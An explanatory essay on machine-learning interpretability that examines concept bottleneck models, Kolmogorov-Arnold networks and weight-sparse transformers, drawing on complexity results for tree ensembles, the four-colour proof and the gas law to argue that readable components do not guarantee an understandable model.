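# Do readable components make an understandable model? Concept bottlenecks, Kolmogorov-Arnold networks and sparse transformers

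## What do concept bottleneck models, Kolmogorov-Arnold networks and sparse transformers make readable?

Interpretable machine learning studies models whose workings people can inspect. A model here is a function that a computer has fitted to data, which takes an input, such as an x-ray or the beginning of a sentence, and returns an output, such as a diagnosis or the next word. The most capable models today are neural networks, very large functions full of learned numbers, and a person learns almost nothing from looking at any one of those numbers. Several research groups have therefore designed networks with parts that people can read. Concept bottleneck models make every decision from a list of concepts with ordinary names. Kolmogorov-Arnold networks compute with curves that a person can plot. Weight-sparse transformers are language models in which almost all the connections are missing.

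Someone can understand every part of a model without understanding the whole, as a decision tree shows. A decision tree takes each case through a series of yes-or-no questions and gives an answer at the end. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) gives the example of a tree whose nodes have plain descriptions such as "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". Suppose a hospital uses such a tree to predict who will need intensive care, and every path through it is twenty questions long. Any nurse can explain any node, and a doctor can follow one patient's twenty questions to the answer. But if the tree branches fully, it has 1,048,575 nodes. If the doctor wants to know which sorts of patient the tree will flag for intensive care, or how its answers will change once the ward adopts a new blood-pressure drug, she can only run it and see.

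A component is a part of a model that a person can inspect on its own, such as a tree node, a weight or a curve. A component is readable if a person who has inspected only that component can state its behaviour correctly. A model is understandable if a person can predict and explain its behaviour on new inputs from a description they can follow. The composition rule is the way a model combines the outputs of its components, for instance by adding them, taking a vote or feeding one component's output into the next. The hospital's tree has a million readable components but is not an understandable model.

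### Neurons, weights and layers

A standard network with two layers, in the notation of *CAT Bond Pricing with Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks* (2026), computes

$$f(\mathbf{x}) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1\mathbf{x} + b_1) + b_2.$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the list of input numbers. A weight is a learned number in one of the tables $W_1$ and $W_2$ that scales the signal on one connection. The learned constants $b_1$ and $b_2$ shift the weighted sums. The function $\sigma$ is fixed in advance. A common choice leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A neuron adds up its weighted inputs and applies $\sigma$ to the total, and a layer is a set of neurons that read the same inputs at the same stage.

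The arithmetic of a weight is easy to follow, since a weight of 0.37 multiplies a signal by 0.37, but the signal usually doesn't represent anything a person can name. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) describe neurons in ordinary language models as activating in unpredictable patterns that match no human concept.

### Concept bottleneck models

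Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, deal with this by forcing the network to pass through human vocabulary. Their model has the form

$$\hat{y} = f(g(x)),$$

where $g$ turns the input $x$ into $k$ concept scores and $f$ turns those scores into the answer $\hat{y}$. The answer depends on the input only through the scores. To build such a model they take an existing network, resize one layer so that it has exactly $k$ neurons, and add a penalty during training that pulls each of these neurons towards one concept that people have labelled in the data.

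One concept bottleneck model grades the severity of knee osteoarthritis from x-rays by first scoring ten concepts that radiologists use, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. Another sorts photographs of birds into 200 species by first predicting 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour. If a radiologist sees that the knee model has scored a smudge as a bone spur, she can change the score and see the new grade.

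Koh and colleagues intend people to read the concept scores. How much more is readable depends on $f$. In the bird model, $f$ is a single layer of 22,400 weights, each connecting one of 112 named attributes to one of 200 named species. In the knee model, $f$ is a small three-layer network, so the ten scores feed into ordinary, unlabelled neurons. In both models, $g$, which produces the scores, is a pretrained deep image network that Koh and colleagues adapted to the task, and nothing in the design makes its weights easier to read. The knee model can give a high score for "bone spur" without showing which pixels produced it, or how.

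Someone also has to check that each score measures the concept it is named after. Koh and colleagues do this by comparing the predicted concepts with human labels on images outside the training set. They write that if the two agree poorly, one should not expect edits to the scores to produce meaningful results.

### Kolmogorov-Arnold networks

Liu and colleagues introduced these networks in *KAN* (2024). An ordinary network has a learned number on each connection and a fixed function in each neuron. In a Kolmogorov-Arnold network, or KAN, each connection carries a learned function of one variable and the nodes only add. A layer computes

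$$x_{l+1,j} = \sum_i \phi_{l,j,i}(x_{l,i}),$$

which means that node $j$ in the next layer takes the value of every node $i$ in the present layer $l$, sends each value through that connection's own curve $\phi_{l,j,i}$, and sums the results. The curves are usually splines, smooth lines that consist of short polynomial pieces. In the version that *seqKAN* (2025) describes, each curve is a weighted sum of a learned spline and the fixed function $x/(1+e^{-x})$. A network with three inputs, three nodes in the middle and one output has 9 + 3 = 12 curves.

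Kolmogorov-Arnold networks (KANs) are named after a theorem that Kolmogorov proved in 1957, after work by Arnold on the three-variable case. It states that any continuous function of several variables, each between 0 and 1, can be written using only continuous one-variable functions and addition. Noorizadegan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, call the design "inspired—rather than dictated" by the theorem. In the theorem, the inner functions are the same whatever the target function, while a KAN learns them from data and can stack many layers. The theorem shows that suitable one-variable functions exist, but it doesn't guarantee that their curves have shapes a person would recognise.

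The case for Kolmogorov-Arnold networks rests on shapes that people can recognise. *seqKAN* attributes their interpretability essentially to grouping several parameters into one spline, which an operator can view as a graph and identify as a familiar function. *SW-KAN* (2026) makes the more ambitious claim that the models are interpretable in a "mathematically meaningful sense" because people can inspect the curves and extract formulas from them.

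The curves in a Kolmogorov-Arnold network and the addition at its nodes are readable, but the values passed between layers are harder to interpret. A curve in the first layer takes a real input, such as a patient's age, while a curve in the second layer takes a sum of several transformed inputs, which has no name. A person can see that a second-layer curve is a parabola without knowing what the squared quantity represents.

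### Weight-sparse transformers

A transformer is the kind of network behind current language models. It reads a text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. For each token, the network keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Each entry in the list is a residual channel. An attention head is a part of a layer that moves information between tokens. It compares a "query" from the current token with a "key" from each earlier token, then mixes in the earlier tokens' "values" according to how well the query and keys match. Other layers consist of ordinary neurons.

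Gao and colleagues keep this architecture, with small changes, and remove most of the connections. They train on Python code, and after every training step they set all but the largest weights in each table to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand remains nonzero. For example, a table that connects 4,000 channels to 4,000 neurons has 16 million entries, and keeping one in a thousand leaves 16,000, or four inputs per neuron on average. Training with so few connections per neuron discourages the network from spreading a single concept across many channels.

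In a sparse transformer, people are meant to read individual nodes and connections. Gao and colleagues define a node as one neuron, one channel of an attention head, or one read from or write to a residual channel. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. A neuron that reads from one channel and writes to one channel therefore involves three nodes and two edges. They label one neuron that is active on opening quotation marks of either type a "quote detector".

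The readable parts of a sparse transformer are its circuits. A circuit is a subset of the nodes and edges that carries out one behaviour, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark at the end of a string. To find one, Gao and colleagues look for the smallest set of nodes that still does the task when every other node is mean-ablated, or frozen at its average value. They did this for twenty simple tasks they designed, and worked through three of the resulting circuits by hand. The rest of the network is just as sparsely connected but has not yet been interpreted.

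### Three notions of transparency

All three designs are called "interpretable". Lipton reviewed the literature of the time and concluded that the word had no formal technical meaning. He used "transparency" for the idea that people can see how a model works, and divided it into notions that apply at different levels.

Simulatability is a property of the entire model. In the strictest sense, Lipton writes, a model is transparent "if a person can contemplate the entire model at once". His working test is whether a person can take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation behind a prediction. He concedes that "reasonable" is subjective, but human cognition is limited enough that the disagreement can span only several orders of magnitude. He also notes an ambiguity that applies to the hospital's tree. A tree can grow much faster in size than in the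 length of one path through it, so there may be two kinds of simulatability, one for the whole model and one for the computation of a single answer.

Decomposability requires that each part of a model (each input, parameter and calculation) "admits an intuitive explanation". Lipton's examples are a decision tree node described in plain text and the weights of a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products.

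Algorithmic transparency is a property of the training procedure. One can prove that training a linear model will arrive at a unique solution, but nobody can guarantee in advance that training a deep network will work on a new problem. The designs above all train deep networks by similar methods, so none of them has this property. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, later used the term instead for a user's ability to follow how a model gets from input to output, which is a property of the finished model.

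In discussing decomposability, Lipton warns that the weights of a linear model seem intuitive but can change with the choice of inputs. The weight that connects vaccination with the risk of flu may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also has data on old age, infancy and immune deficiency, presumably because frail people are more likely both to get the vaccine and to fall ill. A reader who inspects only the vaccination weight would understand the arithmetic but could easily conclude that the vaccine raises the risk of flu. The same caution applies to the 22,400 weights of the bird model, since the weight from "black wings" to a given species depends on which other attributes are on the list.

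He warns that a model's simulatability depends on its size. He argues that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not interpretable by nature, despite their reputation, because a linear model with enough inputs, an unwieldy list of rules or a deep tree could be less transparent than a compact neural network.

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues hold that a simulatable model is also decomposable, but that a decomposable model is simulatable only if it is self-contained enough for a person to reason about it as a whole. The second claim is sound, and the hospital's tree is an example. The first is doubtful on Lipton's wording, because a person could work through a network of ten weights with pencil and paper in a minute and still have no intuitive explanation for any of them. For a model to be understandable, a person must be able both to carry out its calculation and to say what the calculation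 is about.

Researchers still sort models in these terms. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) classifies additive models as decomposable. An additive model has one curve for each input and sums their values, sometimes with extra terms for pairs of inputs. A KAN with one layer and one output is an additive model without the pair terms. The paper classifies decision trees as simulatable, but only by limiting its standard trees to six levels, and therefore to at most 63 questions.

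### Which notion the designs satisfy

The arguments for the three designs are about their parts. Koh and colleagues point to scores that a radiologist can read and edit, the KAN papers to curves, and Gao and colleagues to small circuits whose nodes have describable jobs. These are claims of decomposability, but they fall short of Lipton's definition, which covers every input, parameter and calculation. A concept bottleneck model leaves all of $g$ unexplained. In a KAN, the deeper curves have familiar shapes, but their inputs have no names. Gao and colleagues found that only some nodes in the circuit for closing strings keep a single meaning across all the training data.

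Most people take "interpretable" to mean more than this. A hospital that buys an interpretable model will probably expect its doctors to be able to predict what the model will do with a patient, which is much closer to simulatability. Whether a model meets that expectation depends heavily on its size. The KAN with twelve curves does rather well, because a person can read twelve values off the graphs and add them up in a few minutes. A KAN with two layers of a hundred nodes each has 10,000 curves between them. For the bird model, a person who needs ten seconds for each multiplication would take about 62 hours to work through the final layer for one photograph, not counting the image network that comes before it.

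Lipton advised anyone who calls a model interpretable to fix a specific definition. Gao and colleagues do this with their main measure, the average number of edges in the circuits for their twenty tasks, where fewer edges count as more interpretable. They write that this measure does not fully capture what people intuitively mean by "interpretable", and that their work on individual circuits points to a stronger notion of human understanding, for which they do not yet have a metric.

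## Can a system built only from readable parts be too hard to understand?

A NAND gate has two inputs, each on or off, and one output. The output is off if both inputs are on, and on otherwise. Those two sentences describe everything the gate does, so it is about as readable as a component can be. But NAND gates are enough to build every Boolean function, which is a rule that takes a fixed number of on-or-off inputs and returns on or off. Most of these rules are far too complicated for anyone to understand.

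### Building any function from gates

Wiring one signal to both inputs of a NAND gate makes a NOT gate, whose output is the opposite of the signal. A NAND gate followed by a NOT makes AND, and a NAND gate with a NOT on each input makes OR. With these three gates, an engineer can build any Boolean function from a table of its outputs. She builds an AND for each row in which the output should be on ("input 1 on, input 2 off, input 3 on"), then joins the ANDs with OR.

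Ordinary neurons can also act as logic gates, and *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) gives the weights. For inputs of 0 or 1, a neuron that computes $\max(0,\,1-x)$ is a NOT gate, and one that computes $\max(0,\,x+y-1)$ is an AND gate. A network of such neurons can reproduce any arrangement of gates, although each neuron has only one or two inputs and a function that is easy to state.

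### Most functions have no short description

A function of 20 inputs has a table with $2^{20}$ = 1,048,576 rows, which is also the number of endings on the hospital's twenty-question tree. Each row can have either output, so there are $2^{2^{20}}$ different functions of 20 inputs. Two inputs allow 16 functions and five allow about 4.3 billion, but the number for 20 inputs has 315,653 digits.

There are far more functions than short descriptions. A bit is one binary digit, and there are fewer than $2^L$ strings shorter than $L$ bits. Each string can describe at most one function, so fewer than one function in a thousand has a description at least eleven bits shorter than its full table. Nearly all functions need about a million bits, or some 131,000 characters of plain text, with no pattern that would let a reader skip ahead. This holds for any language chosen in advance, whether English,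 mathematics or a programming language.

The same is true of wiring diagrams. Specifying a NAND gate means naming the source of each of its two inputs. A diagram with 30,000 gates and 20 inputs has 30,020 possible sources, so 15 bits are enough to name one, and 900,000 bits are enough to describe the whole diagram. That is 148,576 bits too few to specify a typical function of 20 inputs, so almost every such function needs more than 30,000 gates.

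Most functions of 20 inputs don't have even a rough short description. Any fixed description will agree with a randomly chosen function on about half of the million rows, and the chance that it agrees on more than 60 percent is below one in $2^{30{,}000}$. There are so few descriptions of up to 30,000 bits, or about 3,700 characters, that even the best of them is unlikely to pass 60 percent. For nearly every function of 20 inputs, a reader with a page of notes could predict the output hardly better than by tossing a coin.

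People can't follow a function whose description is a million patternless bits, but NAND gates can build any such function. Readable components therefore don't guarantee that anyone can understand the whole system. The same is true of one-variable curves, since by the Kolmogorov-Arnold theorem they can be combined with addition to produce any continuous function.

### Trained models are not random functions

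One objection is that nobody trains a model to compute a random function. Models learn from data with regularities, and they belong to the tiny minority of functions whose descriptions are short enough to write down. The 22,400 weights in the bird model's last layer take up about 717,000 bits at 32 bits each, whereas a table of every combination of 112 yes-or-no attributes would have about $5 \times 10^{33}$ rows.

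The objection is right that the counting argument shows only that readable parts don't guarantee an understandable model. But a model can have a short description and still be hard to understand. Suppose a model has 30 on-or-off inputs and 50 clauses. Each clause is a condition on three inputs, such as "input 4 is on, input 9 is off and input 22 is on". The model's output is on if at least one clause holds. Writing the model down means naming an input and a setting 150 times, which takes 900 bits and would fit on a postcard.

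Each clause can be written as a small decision tree with at most three questions on any path. *On Explaining Random Forests with SAT* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2021) shows how to combine such trees into a random forest, a standard model in which each tree votes for an answer and the most common answer wins. The method adds trees that always vote "on", one fewer than there are clauses. Here, that makes 50 trees for the clauses and 49 constant ones, so "on" gets at least 50 of the 99 votes if any clause holds and only 49 if none does.

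A person can work out this model's answer to any single case in a few minutes by going through the clauses, so it passes Lipton's working test for simulatability. But suppose "on" means a hospital sends the patient to intensive care, and a doctor wants to know whether there is any patient the model would not send. She is asking whether the 50 clauses together cover every possible combination of inputs. Logicians call this checking for a tautology, a statement that is true in all cases. The direct way is to try all $2^{30}$ combinations, a little over a billion, which would take her 34 years at one per second without stopping.

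A computer could try them all in seconds, but each added input doubles the number of combinations, and 300 inputs give about $2 \times 10^{90}$. There are many shortcuts. For example, if eight of the clauses cover all eight settings of the same three inputs, the doctor can stop there. But nobody has found a method that avoids exponential growth on every set of clauses, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

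Whether the question is hard depends on the clauses. If someone picked the 50 clauses at random, an average of about 1.35 million of the billion combinations would satisfy none of them, and a few thousand random trials would almost certainly find one. With 150 random clauses, each just as easy to read, the average falls to about two combinations in the billion, and random trials would have almost no chance of finding one.

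### Five questions about a prediction

Barceló and colleagues compare models by this kind of difficulty, measured as the computation needed to answer a given question about a model's prediction. They call one class of models strictly more c-interpretable ("computationally interpretable") than another if the question is provably easier for the first class, given standard assumptions about which problems are hard. In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to ensembles, which combine the votes of several smaller models, and consider five questions.

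A small forest from Izza and Marques-Silva can illustrate all five. It has three trees, which predict whether a patient has heart disease.

- Tree 1 votes yes if the patient has blocked arteries and chest pain.
- Tree 2 votes yes if the patient has poor circulation and weighs over 75 kilograms.
- Tree 3 votes yes for a patient with good circulation if the arteries are blocked, and for a patient with poor circulation if there is chest pain.

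A 70-kilogram patient has blocked arteries, poor circulation and chest pain. Trees 1 and 3 vote yes, so the forest predicts heart disease.

The most basic question is whether certain facts are a sufficient reason for the prediction, meaning that they settle it whatever the other facts are. For this patient, blocked arteries and chest pain settle it. It is harder to find the smallest sufficient reason, which here consists of the same two facts. One can also ask for the smallest change that would reverse the prediction, and here clearing the arteries would be enough.

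The answers to the remaining two questions are numbers. Counting completions means fixing some of the facts and counting how often the prediction stays the same across all settings of the rest. If only the blocked arteries are fixed, the forest predicts heart disease in four of the eight combinations of the other facts. A fact's Shapley value is its share of the credit for the prediction. It is the average change in the probability that the forest predicts heart disease when someone learns that fact, taken over every order in which they could learn all the facts. If each fact is as likely to be true as false, the values for this patient are 0.40 for chest pain, 0.32 for blocked arteries, 0.03 for poor circulation and −0.06 for low weight.

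This forest is small enough for a person to work out what it does in general. If the arteries are blocked, it predicts heart disease exactly when there is chest pain. If they are clear, it does so only for a patient who has chest pain and poor circulation and weighs over 75 kilograms. None of the three trees contains this rule, which comes from their vote, but a person can find it by checking all 16 combinations of the four facts. With 30 facts and a hundred trees, a person would need another method, because there would be about a billion combinations to check.

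### What the vote does to simple models

Bassan and colleagues collected known results on the five questions and proved most of the missing ones. In the table below, "fast" means the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. As far as anyone knows, the time needed to solve NP-complete and coNP-complete problems can grow exponentially. Checking for a tautology is coNP-complete. Computer scientists believe $\Sigma_2^p$-complete problems are harder still, because they would stay hard even for someone who could solve any NP problem instantly. #P-complete problems involve counting solutions as well as finding one, and #P-hard problems are at least as hard.

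| Question | One decision tree | Ensemble of trees | One linear model | Ensemble of linear models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this a sufficient reason? | fast | coNP-complete | fast | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest change? | fast | NP-complete | fast | NP-complete |
| What is the smallest sufficient reason? | NP-complete | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete | fast | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| How many completions? | fast | #P-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete |
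| What is the Shapley value? | fast | #P-hard | #P-complete | #P-hard |

Four of the five questions can be answered quickly for a single tree, but none can for an ensemble of trees. For a single linear model, which here outputs yes if its weighted total reaches a threshold, three can be answered quickly, but again none can for an ensemble. The results cover both simple and weighted majority votes, so they apply to random forests and to the boosted trees common in industry.

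All five questions remain hard for ensembles even when each model's size is capped, as in the example with 50 clauses, where no path through a tree has more than three tests. Bassan and colleagues conclude that the difficulty comes from the aggregation (the composition rule, in the terms used here) and does not depend on the size of the individual models. Adding up separate curves, as an additive model does, creates much less difficulty.

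For neural networks, by contrast, explaining an ensemble is no harder in kind than explaining one network, because the ensemble can be rewritten as a single larger network with a final layer that counts the votes. But the questions are already hard to answer for one network.

### Two linear models or a few trees

The number of models in an ensemble greatly affects how hard the questions are to answer when the models are trees, but it hardly matters when they are linear. Two linear models are enough to make four of the questions hard, and five are enough to make finding the smallest sufficient reason hard.

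The proof for two models can be illustrated with parcels. Suppose that each of 40 inputs records whether a certain parcel is on a lorry, and that two linear models each add up the weights of the parcels on board. One model votes yes if the load is under 500 kilograms, and the other votes yes if it is over 500 kilograms. A tie counts as a yes, so the ensemble outputs no only if the load is exactly 500 kilograms. Finding out whether it ever outputs no therefore requires finding out whether any selection of the parcels weighs exactly that much. This is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete.

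If the parcels' weights were in whole grams, a computer could still solve the lorry problem easily by listing every total up to 500,000 grams that the parcels can reach. The problem becomes hard when the parcels' weights gain digits as the number of parcels grows. Many trained models store their own weights with only a few digits, so we may learn little about them from this proof.

A small ensemble of trees is much easier to analyze than a large one. Every case ends at one leaf, or final answer, in each tree, so a program can answer a question about the whole ensemble by going through the possible combinations of leaves, one from each tree. Three trees with a thousand leaves each have at most a billion combinations. If the number of trees is fixed, four of the five questions can be answered in time polynomial in the trees' size. The exception is finding the smallest sufficient reason, which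 is NP-complete even for one tree. A program can still find a sufficient reason from which no fact can be dropped, though a shorter one may exist.

Bassan and colleagues advise people who care about interpretability to prefer a few deep trees to many shallow ones. This makes sense for a program that has to compute explanations, but it may well be bad advice for a person who has to read the trees. A hundred trees with eight leaves each have about $2 \times 10^{90}$ combinations of leaves, too many to go through, but each tree fits on an index card. A single tree with a million leaves is excellent by the computational measure but too large for anyone to understand.

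### How far the hardness results reach

These worst-case results show that no fast method works for every ensemble if the standard conjectures are true, but most ensembles might still be easy. Izza and Marques-Silva have evidence that they are. They proved that it is very hard in the worst case to decide whether a set of facts is a sufficient reason with no unnecessary facts. They then wrote a program that finds such reasons by translating the forest into logic and using a SAT solver, which searches for ways to make a logical formula true. They trained forests of 100 trees on 32 public datasets with up to 64 input features. On a laptop, the average time per explanation was under a second for all but three datasets, and the longest times occurred when there were many possible answers to choose between.

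The results also concern computers, and how hard a question is for a computer is an unreliable guide to how hard it is for a person. For example, anyone can describe the lorry ensemble in a sentence and predict its output for any load, even if no computer could work out in reasonable time whether it ever answers no. Conversely, a computer can quickly find the smallest change that would reverse the hospital tree's answer for one patient, but the doctor would learn almost nothing from this explanation about how the tree handles other patients.

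Barceló and colleagues present their work as a test of whether a formal measure agrees with the common view of which models are interpretable, and they do not claim that theirs is the definitive notion of interpretability. The measure mostly agrees with the common view. All their questions are easier to answer for trees than for neural networks, and most are easier for linear models than for neural networks. With some further assumptions, the smallest change is easier to find for networks with 6 layers than for networks with 36. But the comparison between a tree and a linear model depends on the question. The smallest sufficient reason is easier to find for a linear model, and completions are easier to count for a tree. They see this dependence on the choice of questions as a weakness of the approach, and hope for a definition that avoids it.

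The results do settle the objection about random functions, because the models in them are short and structured, and some are types that people train every day. Reading every decision tree in a forest still leaves some simple questions about the forest unanswered, and sometimes nobody has a good way to answer them. Experiments are needed to find out how often this is true of trained models.

### A proof that nobody can survey

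Mathematicians have had a similar problem since 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved, with a great deal of help from a computer, that any map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring regions never match. *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem* (Wilson, 2016) traces the question to October 1852, when Francis Guthrie was colouring the counties on a map. The question soon reached the mathematician Augustus De Morgan.

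The plan of the proof is easy to follow. Suppose some maps need five colours, and take the smallest of them. Appel and Haken drew up a list of local arrangements of regions and showed that this map would have to contain at least one of them. For each arrangement, they showed that a smaller map would also need five colours. This is a contradiction, so no such map exists. But according to *Proofs Versus Experiments*, an essay on the philosophical debate about the theorem, the list has more than a thousand subcases, which people cannot in practice construct without running a program.

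Every step in those subcases is elementary, and a patient person could check part of the colouring in any one subcase by hand. But Appel and Haken write that no one can check the whole proof without a computer. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that this made it a new kind of proof. Mathematicians had expected to be able to survey a proof, that is, to go through it and see for themselves that it works. For this one, they had to trust a computer for the part they could not survey.

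Some mathematicians complained that the proof lacked structure and elegance. Calude (2001), in *The Journey of the Four Colour Theorem Through Time*, writes that it forced mathematicians to question their notions of proof and truth. One worry was that the program might contain a mistake. In work published in 2008, Georges Gonthier largely resolved this by writing a version of the proof in a formal language, so that a general proof-checking program could verify every inference. But the complaint about structure remained, because a mathematician can now be almost certain that four colours are enough and still feel that she doesn't know why, beyond the fact that every case in a very long list works out.

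Proofs are in one way an easier case than models, because a proof has a stated conclusion and a model's clauses and trees do not. If every step of a proof is correct, so is the conclusion, even if no one can hold the whole proof in mind.

### Understanding a whole without reading its parts

Readable parts are also not necessary. A litre of air at room temperature contains about $2.5 \times 10^{22}$ molecules, and nobody has ever tracked them all. But anyone can learn that

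$$pV = NkT,$$

where $p$ is the pressure, $V$ the volume, $N$ the number of molecules, $T$ the temperature and $k$ a constant. If someone squeezes the air into half the space at the same temperature, the pressure doubles. Robert Boyle published this relation between pressure and volume in 1662, when nobody could say anything reliable about a single molecule.

The same point holds for a model with unreadable parts, so it doesn't depend on whether molecules, which just fly along until they hit something, count as readable. Suppose a neural network has ten on-or-off inputs and thousands of weights that mean nothing to anyone. An engineer runs it on all 1,024 input combinations and finds that the output is on exactly when six or more inputs are on. She can now describe the network's behaviour in a sentence and predict every answer without understanding any of the weights. She still couldn't say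 how the network counts, and she would have to look inside to change it or use part of it in another network.

So a model with readable parts may still have no description that a person can follow. Readable parts aren't necessary either, since a model with unreadable parts may have a very simple description.

Gases are unusually easy to summarize because pressure is the combined effect of an enormous number of collisions, and the differences between molecules almost completely cancel out. There is no general reason to expect differences between the parts of a trained model to cancel in the same way. A model's output for one patient can depend on a single clause, and any summary that omits this clause will be wrong about her.

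People who understand the parts can also predict when a summary will fail. The gas law becomes inaccurate when a gas is very dense or close to turning into a liquid, because it ignores the space molecules take up and the attraction between them. Someone who knew only the law could find its limits by experiment, one gas at a time, but knowing about molecules lets people predict where the law will be inaccurate. The engineer with ten inputs doesn't need this help, because she has tried every case. But nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of the possible inputs to a model that reads x-rays or Python code, so a rule that has worked on every case so far might fail on the next one.

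## What happens when many readable curves are composed?

A trained Kolmogorov-Arnold network can be displayed as a set of plots. Anyone can see where a single curve rises and falls, but understanding the network requires combining all of them. This can work very well when there are only a few curves. In *KAN*, Liu and colleagues give an example with an imaginary user called Alice.

### From fifteen curves to one formula

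Alice has a table of values of the function

$$f(x,y)=e^{\sin(\pi x)+y^2}$$

but doesn't know the formula. She starts with a network of shape [2,5,1], which means two inputs, five middle nodes and one output, and therefore 2 × 5 + 5 × 1 = 15 curves.

She first trains the network with a penalty on unnecessary curves. Training minimizes

$$\ell_{\text{pred}}+\lambda\sum_l\big(|\Phi_l|_1+S(\Phi_l)\big),$$

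where $\ell_{\text{pred}}$ is the prediction error and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. For each layer $l$, the term $|\Phi_l|_1$ adds up the average size of each curve's output, which pushes curves towards zero. The entropy $S(\Phi_l)$ is small when a few curves account for most of that total. Liu and colleagues needed both terms, because without the entropy the network kept many duplicates of the same curve.

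Next, Alice prunes the network. The program removes a middle node if its largest incoming or largest outgoing curve has an average size below 0.01. This removes four of the five middle nodes and leaves three curves, which look like a sine wave, a parabola and an exponential.

Alice then replaces the three curves with those functions. *Constitutive Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks (CKANs)* (2025) reports that even when a curve looks like a textbook function, replacing it directly rarely gives a good fit. The program therefore looks for four constants that make $c\,f(ax+b)+d$ match the curve. Alice trains these constants a little further, and the error falls to the limit of the computer's arithmetic precision. The program then substitutes the functions into one another and prints the original formula, with 3.14 in place of $\pi$.

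Alice can now predict the network's output for any $x$ and $y$ with a calculator, so she has an understandable model. But Liu and colleagues report that an unlucky random start can leave the network larger than necessary, and that splines with too few pieces make the network more likely to spread one function over several curves. *CAT Bond Pricing with Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks* uses a longer version of the procedure that refits the network after pruning, refits it again after giving the remaining splines more pieces, and then checks the final formula on separate data.

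The method has also worked on a research problem. Liu and colleagues trained a network of shape [17,1,14] to predict a numerical property of mathematical knots, the signature, from 17 others. It was right for 81.6 percent of test knots, compared with 78 percent for a much larger, ordinary network from earlier work at DeepMind. The plots show that the signature depends mostly on one property and slightly on two more, and a network with only those three inputs still reached 78.2 percent. All the inputs meet at a single middle node, so the network reduces each knot to one number, the sum of 17 separate contributions. This makes its 31 curves much easier to follow than the same number of curves in a more interconnected network.

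### What the Kolmogorov-Arnold theorem permits

The Kolmogorov-Arnold theorem also fixes how many curves are enough. It lets one write any continuous function $f$ of $n$ variables between 0 and 1 as

$$f=g_1(s_1)+g_2(s_2)+\dots+g_{2n+1}(s_{2n+1}),$$

where each $s_j$ is a sum $h_{j,1}(x_1)+\dots+h_{j,n}(x_n)$ with one term for each variable, and every $g$ and $h$ is a continuous one-variable function.

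With two variables, this is a network of shape [2,5,1], the one Alice started with. With 20 variables, it has 41 middle nodes and 861 curves. These are enough to represent any continuous function of 20 variables, including one that reproduces any given table of a million patternless outputs. Someone who knows only that a model consists of one-variable functions and additions therefore knows nothing about what the whole model does, except that it is continuous.

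The theorem's curves can be extremely jagged, even fractal, and nobody could read a curve like that. This is one reason researchers long considered the theorem irrelevant to machine learning. But using only smooth or simple curves does not guarantee that a network will be understandable.

It would not. Wang and colleagues proved in 2025 that KANs whose curves consist of straight pieces can exactly reproduce ordinary networks with $\max(0,x)$ neurons, as long as the inputs stay within fixed bounds (reported in Ni, Guo and colleagues, *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, 2026). Those neurons can act as the logic gates from the previous section, so KANs can compute any Boolean function using only straight lines and lines with one bend.

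Liu and colleagues reasonably reply that most functions in science and daily life are smooth and combine a few variables at a time. They hope that deeper networks can represent such functions with smooth curves. To test this, they trained two networks on a function that squares four variables, adds the squares in pairs, takes the sine of each sum and then an exponential. The network with the theorem's two layers and 45 curves learned some wildly oscillating curves, while the one with three layers and 11 curves learned smooth ones. The extra layer made the individual curves easier to read but added a step of composition for the reader to follow.

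There is also some evidence that the form restrains a KAN in practice. Ni and colleagues trained ordinary networks and KANs to memorize random labels for pictures of handwritten digits. Ordinary networks did this more efficiently than KANs made only of splines, so arbitrary functions may be somewhat harder for a KAN to learn, even though nothing rules them out.

### Too many curves

The number of curves grows with the product of the widths of neighbouring layers.

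| Network | Curves |
|---|---|
| Alice's network after pruning, [2,1,1] | 3 |
| Alice's network before pruning, [2,5,1] | 15 |
| Knot signatures, [17,1,14] | 31 |
| Handwritten digits, no middle layer, [784,10] | 7,840 |
| Handwritten digits, 64 middle nodes, [784,64,10] | 50,816 |
| Handwritten digits, 100 middle nodes, [784,100,10] | 79,400 |

The digit networks have 784 inputs because each picture has 28 × 28 pixels. Spending one minute on each curve of the network with 64 middle nodes would take about five months of full-time work. Liu and colleagues trained the smallest and the largest of the three networks. The smallest has no middle layer and only adds up one curve per pixel for each digit. It reached 93.0 percent accuracy on test pictures at best. The largest, with 100 middle nodes, reached 98.2 percent, and an ordinary network also with 100 middle nodes reached 97.9 percent.

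Pruning helps a lot when most of the curves barely affect the output. *KAN 2.0* (2024), a follow-up that adds tools for scientists, considers a sum of 100 squared inputs, each weighted half as much as the one before. The full network is "too dense for straightforward interpretation", but a user can keep only the first five inputs. If the inputs vary independently over the same range, the other 95 account for about 0.1 percent of the output's variance, so the pruned network describes the full one very well.

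Language models have less to prune. Alves (2026), in *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks for Small Language Models*, trained a six-layer language model with KAN layers in place of the ordinary neuron layers. The model is tiny by current standards, with about 10 million parameters, but it has 884,736 curves. Alves could reconstruct every curve and rank them all by activity. Only 0.4 percent were inactive, and 87.8 percent were clearly not straight lines. Removing the least active 20 to 25 percent hardly affected the model's predictions, but left more than 660,000 curves. An ordinary network tolerated a similar amount of pruning.

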